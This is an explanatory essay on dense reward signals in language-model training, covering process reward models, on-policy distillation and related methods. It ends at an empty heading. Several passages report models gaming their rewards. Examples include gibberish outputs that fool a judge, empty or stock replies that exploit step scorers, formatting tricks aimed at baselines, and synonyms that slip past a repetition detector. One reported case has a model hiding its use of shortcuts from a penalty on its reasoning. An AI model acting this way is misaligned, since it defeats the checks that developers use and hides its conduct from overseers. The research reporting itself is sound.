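# Dense reward signals in language model training: how much supervision, and how reliable over long tasks

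## Sparse and dense training signals, and what makes a signal reliable

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of existing text. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to make it good at tasks such as solving mathematics problems or operating software. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

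A sparse reward is one number for a whole attempt, for instance 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A dense reward gives many numbers, one for every step of the reasoning or even for every token. Dense rewards can teach more per attempt, but they are harder to produce. Developers can easily check a final answer against an answer key, but they have no key for half-finished reasoning, so they usually rely on a second model to judge it, and that model can be wrong.

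### How a model learns from its own attempts

A rollout is one complete attempt by the model during training, either a full written solution or, for an agent that uses tools such as a web browser, a full sequence of actions. The prefix is the part of the rollout generated so far. The model uses the prompt and the prefix to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then samples one token from these probabilities, adds it to the prefix, and repeats the process. The horizon is the number of tokens or turns in a rollout, or the number of them that training uses.

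Most of the algorithms in this area are versions of the policy gradient. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces it to a product of two factors:

change in parameters ∝ Ψₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π is the model (the "policy"), sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens before position t, and aₜ is the token the model generated at that position. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes this token more likely. Ψₜ is a score for how good the token was, and training makes the token more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. The formula needs a value of Ψₜ at every token, but an outcome reward provides only one number for all of them.

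In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy described a model that tries a problem 100 times and gets it right 3 times. If a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.03. Algorithms commonly subtract this average as a baseline to reduce noise in the updates, so each correct attempt scores +0.97 and each wrong one −0.03. Lambert explains that every token in an attempt gets the same score unless the algorithm has a value network, which is another model that estimates at each token how well the attempt is going. Karpathy called giving every token the same score "sucking supervision through a straw". A correct solution may contain two false starts before the idea that worked, and those false starts also get +0.97.

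The method still works because the errors average out. Over enough rollouts, false starts appear more often in failures than in successes, so the average update points in the right direction as long as the check on the final answer is sound. Individual updates are unreliable because their variance is high, so training needs a great many rollouts.

Credit assignment is the problem of finding out which tokens, steps or actions were responsible for the result, and it gets harder as tasks get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, reports that an answer to a school-level mathematics problem runs to about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, averages about 23,000 on problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition. In one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged about 131,000 tokens over about 64 turns, where a turn is one cycle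 of reading an observation, writing a response and acting. If such an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and fails, the dozens of sensible actions that followed receive the same penalty as the mistake.

### From one score to one per candidate token

The outcome reward is the sparsest training signal. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares it to learning chess without a coach, where the player finds out who won each game but not which moves mattered.

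The next denser option is to score each turn. *TRACE* (2026) does this for agents, so that useful progress partway through a task can earn credit even when the task fails. Reinforcement learning has long used this idea. Temporal-difference learning, from the 1980s, estimates how much each transition changes the value of the current situation, and reward shaping adds intermediate rewards based on similar differences. Within a single answer, the natural unit to score is the reasoning step, and a process reward model is trained to score each one.

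A score for every token is finer still. On-policy distillation (OPD) gets these scores from a second language model, the teacher, which is usually stronger than the model in training, the student. The student generates a rollout, and the teacher processes the same text and computes the probability it would have assigned to each token. "On-policy" means that the current version of the student generates the text. In off-policy distillation, the student imitates text that the teacher generated. In the chess comparison, this is like watching a grandmaster play, while OPD is closer to having a coach grade each of the player's own moves.

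The densest signal comes from the teacher's probabilities for every token the student could have generated at a position, including those it did not. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three versions of OPD, which use only the token the student sampled, the k tokens the student ranks highest, or the full vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large production model, describes full-vocabulary OPD with a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, which means over two billion teacher scores for a 23,000-token answer. Storing them all was impractical, so DeepSeek's engineers kept only the output of the teacher's last internal layer at each position and recomputed the scores from it during training.

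### Scoring a four-token answer by hand

The usual per-token score in OPD is the log-ratio reward, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for a token to the student's. It is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative when the teacher gives it a lower one. In an invented example, a student answers the question "What is 2 + 3 × 4?" with "Add first: 20". The correct answer is 14.

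| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| first | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.30 |
| : | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.22 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |

An outcome reward would penalize all four tokens equally. The log-ratio reward penalizes "first" most, because that is where the answer went wrong. "Add" gets a smaller penalty, since a good answer could begin "Add 2 to 12". The wrong number at the end gets a small positive score, because 20 is the natural continuation of "Add first:". Thinking Machines observed the same pattern in a real rollout about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The heaviest penalties fell on tokens that opened misleading phrases, and the wrong final answer received no penalty.

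Averaging the log-ratio over what the student might generate, and flipping the sign, gives the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. It is zero when the two are identical. Suppose that after "Add" the student has only two options, "first" at 0.6 and "the" at 0.4, and that the teacher gives them 0.06 and 0.94. The reverse KL at that position is

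0.6 × ln(0.6/0.06) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.94) ≈ 1.38 − 0.34 = 1.04

Sampled-token OPD uses only one of the two terms at a time. It gives −2.30 in 60% of rollouts and +0.85 in the other 40%, which averages to −1.04. The full-vocabulary version computes the 1.04 directly, which removes that source of noise. It also indicates which tokens should gain probability. In the sampled-token version, a negative score lowers the sampled token's probability without identifying a better token. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the other tokens then gain probability roughly in proportion to what they already had, so a good token that the student almost never generates gains little.

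A per-token score does not fully solve credit assignment. In the simplest form of on-policy distillation (OPD), each token's score reflects only the disagreement between student and teacher at that position, not the token's effect on the rest of the answer. Song and Zheng cite a constructed case in which an early decision causes trouble only later, and the token-by-token update gives that decision no credit or blame. Adding up the later scores would fix this in principle, but it would bring back much of the variance.

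### Density and reliability

Supervision density is the number of separately scored positions in a rollout. An outcome reward provides one score for the whole rollout, while token-level OPD scores every token. Full-vocabulary scoring adds detail at each position without changing the number of positions. Density does not measure how good the scores are.

Supervision reliability is how well the score at a position predicts whether changing the model's behaviour there would improve the final result. Zhang defines the underlying quantity using two sets of many rollouts, both starting from the exact situation before a token or action. One set continues with the original choice and the other with an alternative, and the quantity is the difference between their average final rewards. A score is reliable to the extent that it agrees with this difference, at least in sign. Running the comparison at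 every token of a long answer would take far too much compute, so practical dense rewards approximate it.

Logs alone cannot always replace the experiment. Zhang describes an agent that always succeeds, and whose choice between two actions always happens to match a hidden fact about its environment. The first action may work every time and the second only when the hidden fact favours it, or the reverse. The logs would be identical in both cases, even though the better action is different.

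The log-ratio reward is a stand-in that measures agreement with the teacher. Thinking Machines call reverse KL "unhackable", meaning that a low value always corresponds to behaviour that has high probability under the teacher. That seems right, but it makes the signal's reliability depend on the teacher. Song and Zheng cite another constructed example in which the teacher earns a higher average reward than the student, but a training step toward the teacher still lowers the student's reward.

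Correct scores also differ in how much they contribute. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) criticizes standard on-policy distillation (OPD) for weighting every token the same, although tokens differ in how much they matter later and in whether the student can currently learn from them. Two scores may also teach the student the same thing. Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) caution in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* that the number of supervised tokens can greatly overstate the usable signal.

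Some arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. This is an illustration and not a model of any real system. Suppose that each score equals the true value plus two errors: a bias b that all the scores share, and noise with variance s² that is independent from one score to the next. The mean of n scores then has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/n

If b = 0.2 and s = 1, the error with 100 scores is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. With 10,000 scores it is 0.04 + 0.0001, or about 0.04. Collecting a hundred times as many scores therefore removes about a fifth of the error, and adding more would barely reduce it further. Halving the bias while keeping 100 scores would reduce the error to 0.02. An unbiased judge would need only 25 scores to reach 0.04.

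The bias b is harmful when it depends on the model's behaviour, so that the same sort of mistake earns the same undeserved credit each time. Subtracting a baseline would cancel a constant bias, such as an extra 0.2 on every score. Karpathy described an extreme case of the harmful kind to Patel. A model trained against a language-model judge suddenly achieved perfect scores in mathematics, but its solutions trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judge happened to rate as correct. Training made this worse, since reinforcement learning searches for outputs that score well and makes them more likely.

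Experiments on faulty checkers of final answers show a similar difference between noise and bias. Earlier analyses had mostly treated a checker's mistakes as random and concluded that they only slow training down. Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, instead introduced systematic mistakes into arithmetic training. Consistently rejecting certain correct answers had much the same effect as random noise. Consistently accepting certain wrong answers could leave the model stuck at a mediocre level or make its performance collapse, depending on the pattern of the mistakes, not their number. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with noise mainly affecting the speed of learning, so long as the reward remains informative on the whole. The two findings are compatible. The second paper also notes that the errors of model-based checkers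 are "neither uniform nor independent", which counts against the s²/n term in the illustration, because positively correlated errors average out more slowly than that term implies.

### How small departures compound

A score's reliability can also change along a rollout. The explanation predates large language models and comes from research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert.

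*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that trains only on situations the expert encountered and errs with probability ε per step in those situations. A mistake can put the learner in a situation its training didn't cover, and in the worst case it then errs at every remaining step. This is called compounding error. Over a task of T steps, there are T chances to make a first mistake, and each can lead to up to T mistakes, so the bound on expected mistakes is T²ε, compared with about Tε if mistakes didn't compound. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the worst case to 40. This quadratic growth is a worst case, but it does occur in some problems.

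Their remedy was an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. It then runs that policy, has the expert label the right action in each situation the policy reached, adds those labels to the data, and trains a new policy on everything collected so far. It repeats these steps with each new policy. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering a car in a racing game, playing Super Mario Bros. and recognising handwriting, and it outperformed earlier approaches on the two games.

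With DAgger the bound becomes uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most mistakes that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the task. With u = 3, the bound in the 100-step example falls from 10 mistakes to 0.3. If the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

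OPD applies the same idea to language models, and Thinking Machines name DAgger as an inspiration. A student trained only on the teacher's polished solutions has no practice continuing from its own flawed attempts. In OPD, the student trains on prefixes it wrote itself, including those with mistakes.

This moves the difficulty to the teacher. A human driver who sees a car on the grass knows how to get back to the track, but a language-model teacher has to score tokens that follow thousands of others it would not have generated. The further the student's rollout moves from text the teacher would generate (prefix drift), the less reason there is to trust the scores. Song and Zheng write, "Teacher reliability is conditional on the student's history." In one study they review, which used questions about images, leaving more of the student's erroneous reasoning in the prefix shifted the teacher's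 preference from the correct answer toward the student's wrong one. Because the scores share this bias, adding more of them does not average it out, and a longer rollout adds the positions where the bias is likely to be worst. Li and colleagues, who measured a similar decline in reliability in mathematics training in April 2026, called it a "fundamental tension between supervision density and supervision reliability".

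## Rewarding each reasoning step with a learned scorer

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model retrained to judge the steps of a solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early one, which OpenAI built using GPT-4 and a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH. The researchers first trained a generator to write each step on its own line. Human labellers then marked each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly, because each of these must contain a step that the PRM had misjudged. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels.

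The PRM reads the problem and the solution up to the end of a step, then predicts the label a person would give that step. Lambert explains that the training loss is computed only at the tokens where a step ends. To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that its steps were correct. A single doubtful step is therefore enough to give a solution a low score. For example, probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90 give a score of 0.25.

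The researchers tested the PRM by having it pick one of up to 1,860 generated solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. A program checked the final answers, and 78.2% of the picks were correct. A scorer trained only on final answers did clearly worse, as did choosing the most common answer. Because that scorer and the PRM had been trained on different data, the researchers also ran a smaller comparison that trained both kinds of scorer on identical solutions, with the large PRM providing the labels instead of humans. Training on step labels again gave better results. On 234 questions from recent American exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the PRM's picks were correct 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome-trained scorer.

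All of this evidence concerns choosing among finished answers. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the generator never changed in response to the PRM. In that setting, a badly reasoned solution that the PRM overrates does harm only if the generator happens to write it. Reinforcement learning makes such solutions more common by rewarding them.

### Why adding up step scores fails

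Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used a PRM as a training reward and investigated what went wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, it scored 57.5 out of 100, slightly above the previous best of 56.5.

Standard reinforcement learning credits a step with the sum of all the rewards from that step onward:

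Qₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the PRM's score for step t, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, all rewards count equally. Because the sum grows with the number of steps, a long, wrong solution can earn more than a short, correct one. For example, if scores run from −1 to 1, a correct solution with three steps at 0.9 earns 2.7, while a solution with nine harmless restatements at 0.9 and one fatal error at −0.7 earns 7.4.

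The form of the steps matters as well as their number. Cheng and colleagues give a real rollout on a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps discuss how to proceed, and the other six carry out the calculation and get it wrong. The last two columns show the credit each step receives when training adds up the scores and when it uses PURE, the team's proposed alternative.

| Step | PRM score | Credit from summing | Credit under PURE |
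|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing makes the thinking steps more likely and every solving step less likely, including the two that the PRM rated highly. A model can therefore raise its reward by discussing the problem without solving it. One trained model answered a trigonometry question with seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities to apply, but computed no values.

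PURE replaces the sum with a minimum. Training maximizes the expected value of min(r₁, …, rₙ), the score of the worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one receives that minimum as its credit, and the steps after it receive zero. In the rollout above, the worst step is the seventh, so steps 1 to 7 would get −0.70 each. In practice the team used a softened version, which multiplies each score by a weight:

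rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

It then adds up the weighted scores as usual. Low scores get large weights, and as T approaches zero the result approaches the strict minimum. The table uses T = 1, and the training runs used T = 0.1. Every step now loses probability, as it would after a wrong final answer, and the first wrong step loses the most. Padding no longer helps, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

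The experiments used about 8,000 MATH problems and three small Qwen models from Alibaba, with eight answers per problem. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, summing the step scores made training collapse at step 25, after about 12,800 answers. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5 before training to around 30. Adding verified final answers to the reward didn't prevent or delay the collapse. When the minimum step score was used instead, training on PRM scores alone reached 49.3, about the same as the 48.3 from verified answers alone. The runs that used the PRM also needed only about 30% as many training steps as the run on verified answers alone to reach the same accuracy on the MATH test. This is a real gain from dense rewards, but the step count leaves out the compute needed to run a second 7-billion-parameter model.

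Using the minimum delayed exploitation of the PRM but did not prevent it. At about step 270 of the run on PRM scores alone, the PRM's rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to return nothing. A PRM of this kind scores each step using only the text up to that point. "Thank you." contains no error, and the PRM cannot detect that no solution will follow. Cheng and colleagues saw such exploitation in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone.

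Another failure came from the choice of baseline. In one version, the team subtracted the other answers' average score per step, once for every step in an answer. Suppose this average is 0.1 and two answers each total 0.9. The one with nine steps gets 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the one with a single step gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The program recognized steps by the blank lines between them, so the model stopped writing blank lines and put its whole solution into one step. Computing the baseline over tokens fixed the problem.

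To stop the empty replies, the team supplied the correct answer for about 800 of the 8,000 problems and used only the PRM to score the rest. Training was then about as stable as with verified answers throughout, and the average rose to 53.3. Most of that increase comes from one test, AMC23, which has 40 problems. The mixed reward scored 82.5% on it, and both single rewards scored 60.0%. On the other four tests, the mixed reward averaged 46.0 and the single rewards 45.4 and 45.3. The mixed reward also had the best average on the other two models, by two to three points, so it probably helps, but by less than the 53.3 average suggests. All the scores come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, which somewhat inflates the results for every method.

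The verified answers also had limits. When the team doubled the weight of the PRM's scores on another model, training collapsed at step 365. Long, repetitive answers had begun to pass the final-answer check four steps earlier, and the model learned to produce them within five updates. Giving zero reward to answers that a repetition detector flagged did not help much, because the model switched to near-synonyms that the detector missed.

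### Bonuses that cancel along a path

Ng, Harada and Russell studied the same kind of problem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). One of their examples was a simulated bicycle whose controller earned a bonus for progress towards a goal and no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in small circles. Their solution, potential-based shaping, pays for changes in the situation instead of for the situation itself:

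F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

F is the bonus for moving from situation s to situation s′. The potential, Φ, is any function that assigns a number to each situation. For a language model, Φ could be a PRM's estimate of the chance that the solution will succeed, given the prefix. Developers add F to the true reward and set the potential to zero once the answer is finished.

In an invented example with γ = 1, Φ starts at 0.2 for the bare question. It is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 after the solution's three steps, then drops to 0 when the answer ends. The bonuses are +0.3, −0.1, +0.5 and −0.9, which add up to −0.2. The table compares this solution with a padded version and with an empty reply that the PRM overrates.

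| Answer | PRM scores of its steps | Sum | Minimum | Total shaping bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| The same, with padding | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| "Thank you." | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.2 |

The padded answer scores best under the sum, and the empty reply scores best under the minimum. The shaping bonus gives neither an advantage, because each potential along the way is added once and subtracted once. Only the starting potential is left, and it is the same for every answer to the question, so the verified reward alone determines which answer is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this holds for any Φ, however inaccurate.

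The PRM can still affect how fast the model learns. From any step onward, the remaining bonuses add up to −Φ of the current prefix, so the step's credit is the final reward minus the PRM's estimate of success before that step. The estimate acts as a baseline. Its quality determines whether it reduces or adds noise in the updates, but it doesn't change the average update.

Shaping can't train a model without a verified reward, because the bonuses add up to the same total for every answer. PURE, by contrast, could train on 7,200 problems without reference answers. The bonuses also cancel only if the potential drops to zero at the end. If a developer leaves that term out, the total becomes the last potential minus the first, and the "Thank you." reply again scores highest.

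### A PRM as the only reward

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, studied training in which a PRM supplies the whole reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on problems from the 2024 AIME using GRPO, an algorithm that takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same problem. They used two public PRMs. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and its score at the last step served as the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is meant to detect the first wrong step, so the reward was the lowest score of any step. The team measured accuracy throughout but did not include it in the reward.

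With the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model gave the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is high. This is much the same failure as PURE's "Thank you.", which also occurred when the reward was the lowest step score.

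The Skywork run produced long, elaborate solutions, and Tiwari and colleagues wanted to know how much of the higher reward came from style. They took the trained model's answers to problems from the 2025 AIME, which it had not trained on, and reworded them without changing the mathematics. The original model's answers had an average reward of 0.246 and the trained model's 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered the trained model's average to 0.472. The team attributes this loss of 0.169, or 43% of the gain, to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but with accuracy this low it is hardly evidence of better reasoning. The PRM may be scoring wrong mathematics too highly regardless of wording.

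One weakness of the experiment as a test of PRMs in general is that a 1.5-billion-parameter model seldom solves any AIME problems, so even a perfect scorer would have had few correct solutions to reward. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one problem. The team also reports no comparison run that used verified answers as the reward. Cheng and colleagues started from a model that already solved 72% of the MATH test, and their PRM produced real gains for a couple of hundred training steps before the model began to exploit it. A PRM probably fails sooner when good solutions are rare, because mistakes in its scoring are then the easiest source of reward.

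The result shows that a test on fixed text can miss how much style affects a PRM's scores. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions, the score from a larger version of the Skywork PRM changed by only 0.02 on average. The effect was much larger in text that a model had learned to write for a PRM. This supports the argument in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) that developers should judge a PRM by the model trained with it. Because of this problem, *VeriGate* (2026) advises against using PRM scores as the main reward and proposes gating them with a verifier.

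Scoring the reasoning can also change how much it shows about the model's behavior. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, but an accident at Google complicates that argument. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that training mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google estimated the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model, and Vincent Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the company's safety report. Open talk of shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the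 penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

### A scorer that keeps learning

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts in the model's January 2025 paper. According to the paper, steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels were not good enough and human labelling does not scale. The model being trained can also exploit a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computing and complicates the whole process. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) summarizes the conclusion that PRMs are useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but that their drawbacks outweigh their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning.

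Cui and colleagues published a reply of sorts within weeks, in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), known as PRIME. Their method needs no step labels and no definition of a step. It builds on a result in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which shows how a scorer that learns only whether whole answers are right can also produce a reward for each token:

rₜ = β ln [π_φ(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎)]

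Here yₜ is the token at position t, y₍<ₜ₎ is the prompt and the tokens before it, π_φ is the scorer, π_ref is a fixed reference model, and β is a scaling constant. The formula has the same form as a teacher's log-ratio reward, but it doesn't require a stronger model because the scorer learns from verified outcomes. Training adjusts the scorer so that the token rewards add up to a high total for correct answers and a low total for wrong ones.

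For example, the scorer might give the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, while the reference model gives them 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4. With β = 1, the token rewards are +0.69, 0 and −1.39, which add up to −0.69. The logistic function converts this total into a one-in-three chance that the answer is correct. If the answer was correct, the update raises the total.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how PRIME uses a learned scorer. The model being trained writes several answers to each problem, and a verifier grades them. PRIME keeps only the problems that received both right and wrong answers and updates the scorer on those answers. It then trains the model on both the scorer's token rewards and the verifier's grades.

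Updating the scorer on the model's own latest answers addresses the exploitation. If an empty reply starts to earn a high total, the verifier marks it wrong and the next update lowers that total. A frozen PRM, like the ones in the experiments above, has no such correction. PRIME still has to train a second model alongside the first, so it only partly answers DeepSeek's objection about the resources required. It also needs an answer key, as Cheng and colleagues point out.

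The weak point is how the scorer divides credit among tokens. A verified outcome indicates only whether the total should be higher or lower. In the three-token example, swapping the first and last rewards would leave the total unchanged, so the label alone gives no reason to prefer either division. The scorer has to learn the division from many answers that share some tokens and differ in others. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) notes that such token rewards are noisy and often generalize poorly. However, *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that adding step labels to a scorer of this type didn't improve it further. That result comes from scoring finished answers to MATH problems, so it doesn't show that the token rewards are accurate enough to train on.

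Training with PRIME raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six tests from 23.3 to 36.0 in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026). PRIME also uses verified outcomes, so an unknown part of that gain would have come without token rewards. Cheng and colleagues list PRIME's published model at 48.9 on their five tests, barely above the 48.3 of their own run on verified answers alone, but the two models had different training data and starting points.

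## Scoring every token with a teacher model: Qwen3 and Thinking Machines

PRIME trains its scorer to score each token using answers marked right or wrong. On-policy distillation (OPD) takes its token scores from an existing language model, so it needs neither an answer key nor a specially trained scorer. The method goes back to two 2023 papers. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues) used a policy gradient to minimize the reverse KL between student and teacher, and *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues) introduced GKD, a version that works with several measures of how much the two models differ.

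### The training loop

The version that Thinking Machines published in October 2025 repeats four steps:

1. The student generates rollouts. For every token it samples, the program records the logarithm of the probability the student gave that token.
2. The teacher processes the same text and returns the logarithm of its own probability for each token. This takes a single forward pass, because the text already exists and the teacher can evaluate all positions in parallel. Generating the text takes one pass per token.
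3. The program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The difference is the log-ratio reward, which becomes the token's advantage, the Ψₜ of the policy gradient. For "first" in the arithmetic example, it is −2.81 − (−0.51) = −2.30.
4. The policy gradient updates the student with these advantages, and the new student writes the next batch.

Scoring every token with a teacher is easy to add to existing reinforcement learning software. Many programs already penalize a model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself, and Thinking Machines only had to replace that copy with the teacher. Training can also use unfinished rollouts, since a token's score doesn't depend on the final answer.

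Thinking Machines set the discount factor, γ, to zero, so a token's advantage leaves out the rewards of later tokens. They acknowledge that a positive factor is "more mathematically correct", but it did not improve their results. Gu and colleagues had kept the later rewards, and found that summing them favoured short answers so strongly that student models began to return empty ones, so they added a correction for length.

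### A tenth of the GPU hours

Alibaba put its largest Qwen3 models through four stages of post-training, two of them reinforcement learning. For six smaller models, it replaced these stages with distillation. Each student first imitated text written by larger Qwen3 models and then went through OPD with a teacher of 32 billion or 235 billion parameters. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares OPD with reinforcement learning on the 8-billion-parameter model. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, saved after the imitation phase, and used only mathematics and programming problems.

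| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| + reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| + OPD | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

OPD did better than reinforcement learning on every test with about a tenth of the computing time. The Qwen team also argues that OPD widened the range of problems the student could solve. With OPD, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025. With reinforcement learning, the AIME 2024 share did not change. Each exam has 30 problems, so each increase is one problem, which is weak evidence for the team's argument.

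The GPU hours don't include training the teacher. The two possible teachers scored 81.4 and 85.7 on AIME 2024, so the OPD student could learn abilities from its teacher that the reinforcement learning student had to learn without one. The teacher's abilities also came partly from reinforcement learning, which raised the 235-billion-parameter model's score from 70.1 to 85.1.

The omission is reasonable for Alibaba, which wanted the large models anyway. Song and Zheng also point out that the work of preparing a teacher can serve several uses. The 8-billion-parameter student saved about 16,000 GPU hours. If all six students had saved that much, the total would be about 97,000 hours, though the true figure depends on their very different sizes. A developer trying to build its first strong model has no such teacher.

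The table also gives only one end point for each method, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning had levelled off well before 17,920 hours or was still improving.

### Recovering a trained policy in ten steps

Thinking Machines tried to replicate this result with public models. They first trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with no post-training, on 400,000 prompts with answers from another reasoning model. This raised its score on AIME 2024 to 60%. On-policy distillation (OPD) then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts with four rollouts each.

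Extrapolating from the earlier part of the training curve, Thinking Machines estimated that reaching 70% through further imitation would have taken about 2 million prompts in total. OPD used about a ninth of the compute this would need if the teacher's answers already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher had to generate them. Thinking Machines' comparison with reinforcement learning relies on Alibaba's figures.

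The post's compute estimates assume the 32-billion-parameter teacher, but according to a footnote, the actual teacher was Qwen3-8B, which performed slightly better in that role. Qwen3-8B is the post-trained version of the student's base model, and Alibaba made it by distilling larger models. The experiment therefore shows the student recovering some of the results of post-training that Alibaba had already done.

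Another experiment isolates the effect of dense rewards more cleanly. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on a mathematics dataset, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They then used the resulting model to teach a fresh copy of the base model, with a LoRA of the same size. The student could represent what the teacher had learned, since the two had the same architecture and starting point.

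Reinforcement learning had taken 70 steps to reach its final AIME score. The student matched that score in fewer than 10 steps, and the reverse KL fell almost to zero. Thinking Machines estimated that on-policy distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer steps and 50 to 100 times less compute. Compute fell by more than the number of steps because distillation also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches.

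If the teacher's training is counted, distillation took more steps than reinforcement learning alone to reach the same result. The teacher needed 70 steps of reinforcement learning before distillation could start, which brought the total to nearly 80. This is consistent with Thinking Machines' explanation, which describes reinforcement learning as mostly a search for good strategies and distillation as a shortcut for learning a strategy that the search has already found.

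The dense signal also reduced the number of problems needed. In another run, the student trained on a single calculus problem for 20 steps of 256 rollouts each and came close to the teacher's AIME score. Repeated training on one problem with an outcome reward often leads a model to memorize the final answer.

### Bits per episode

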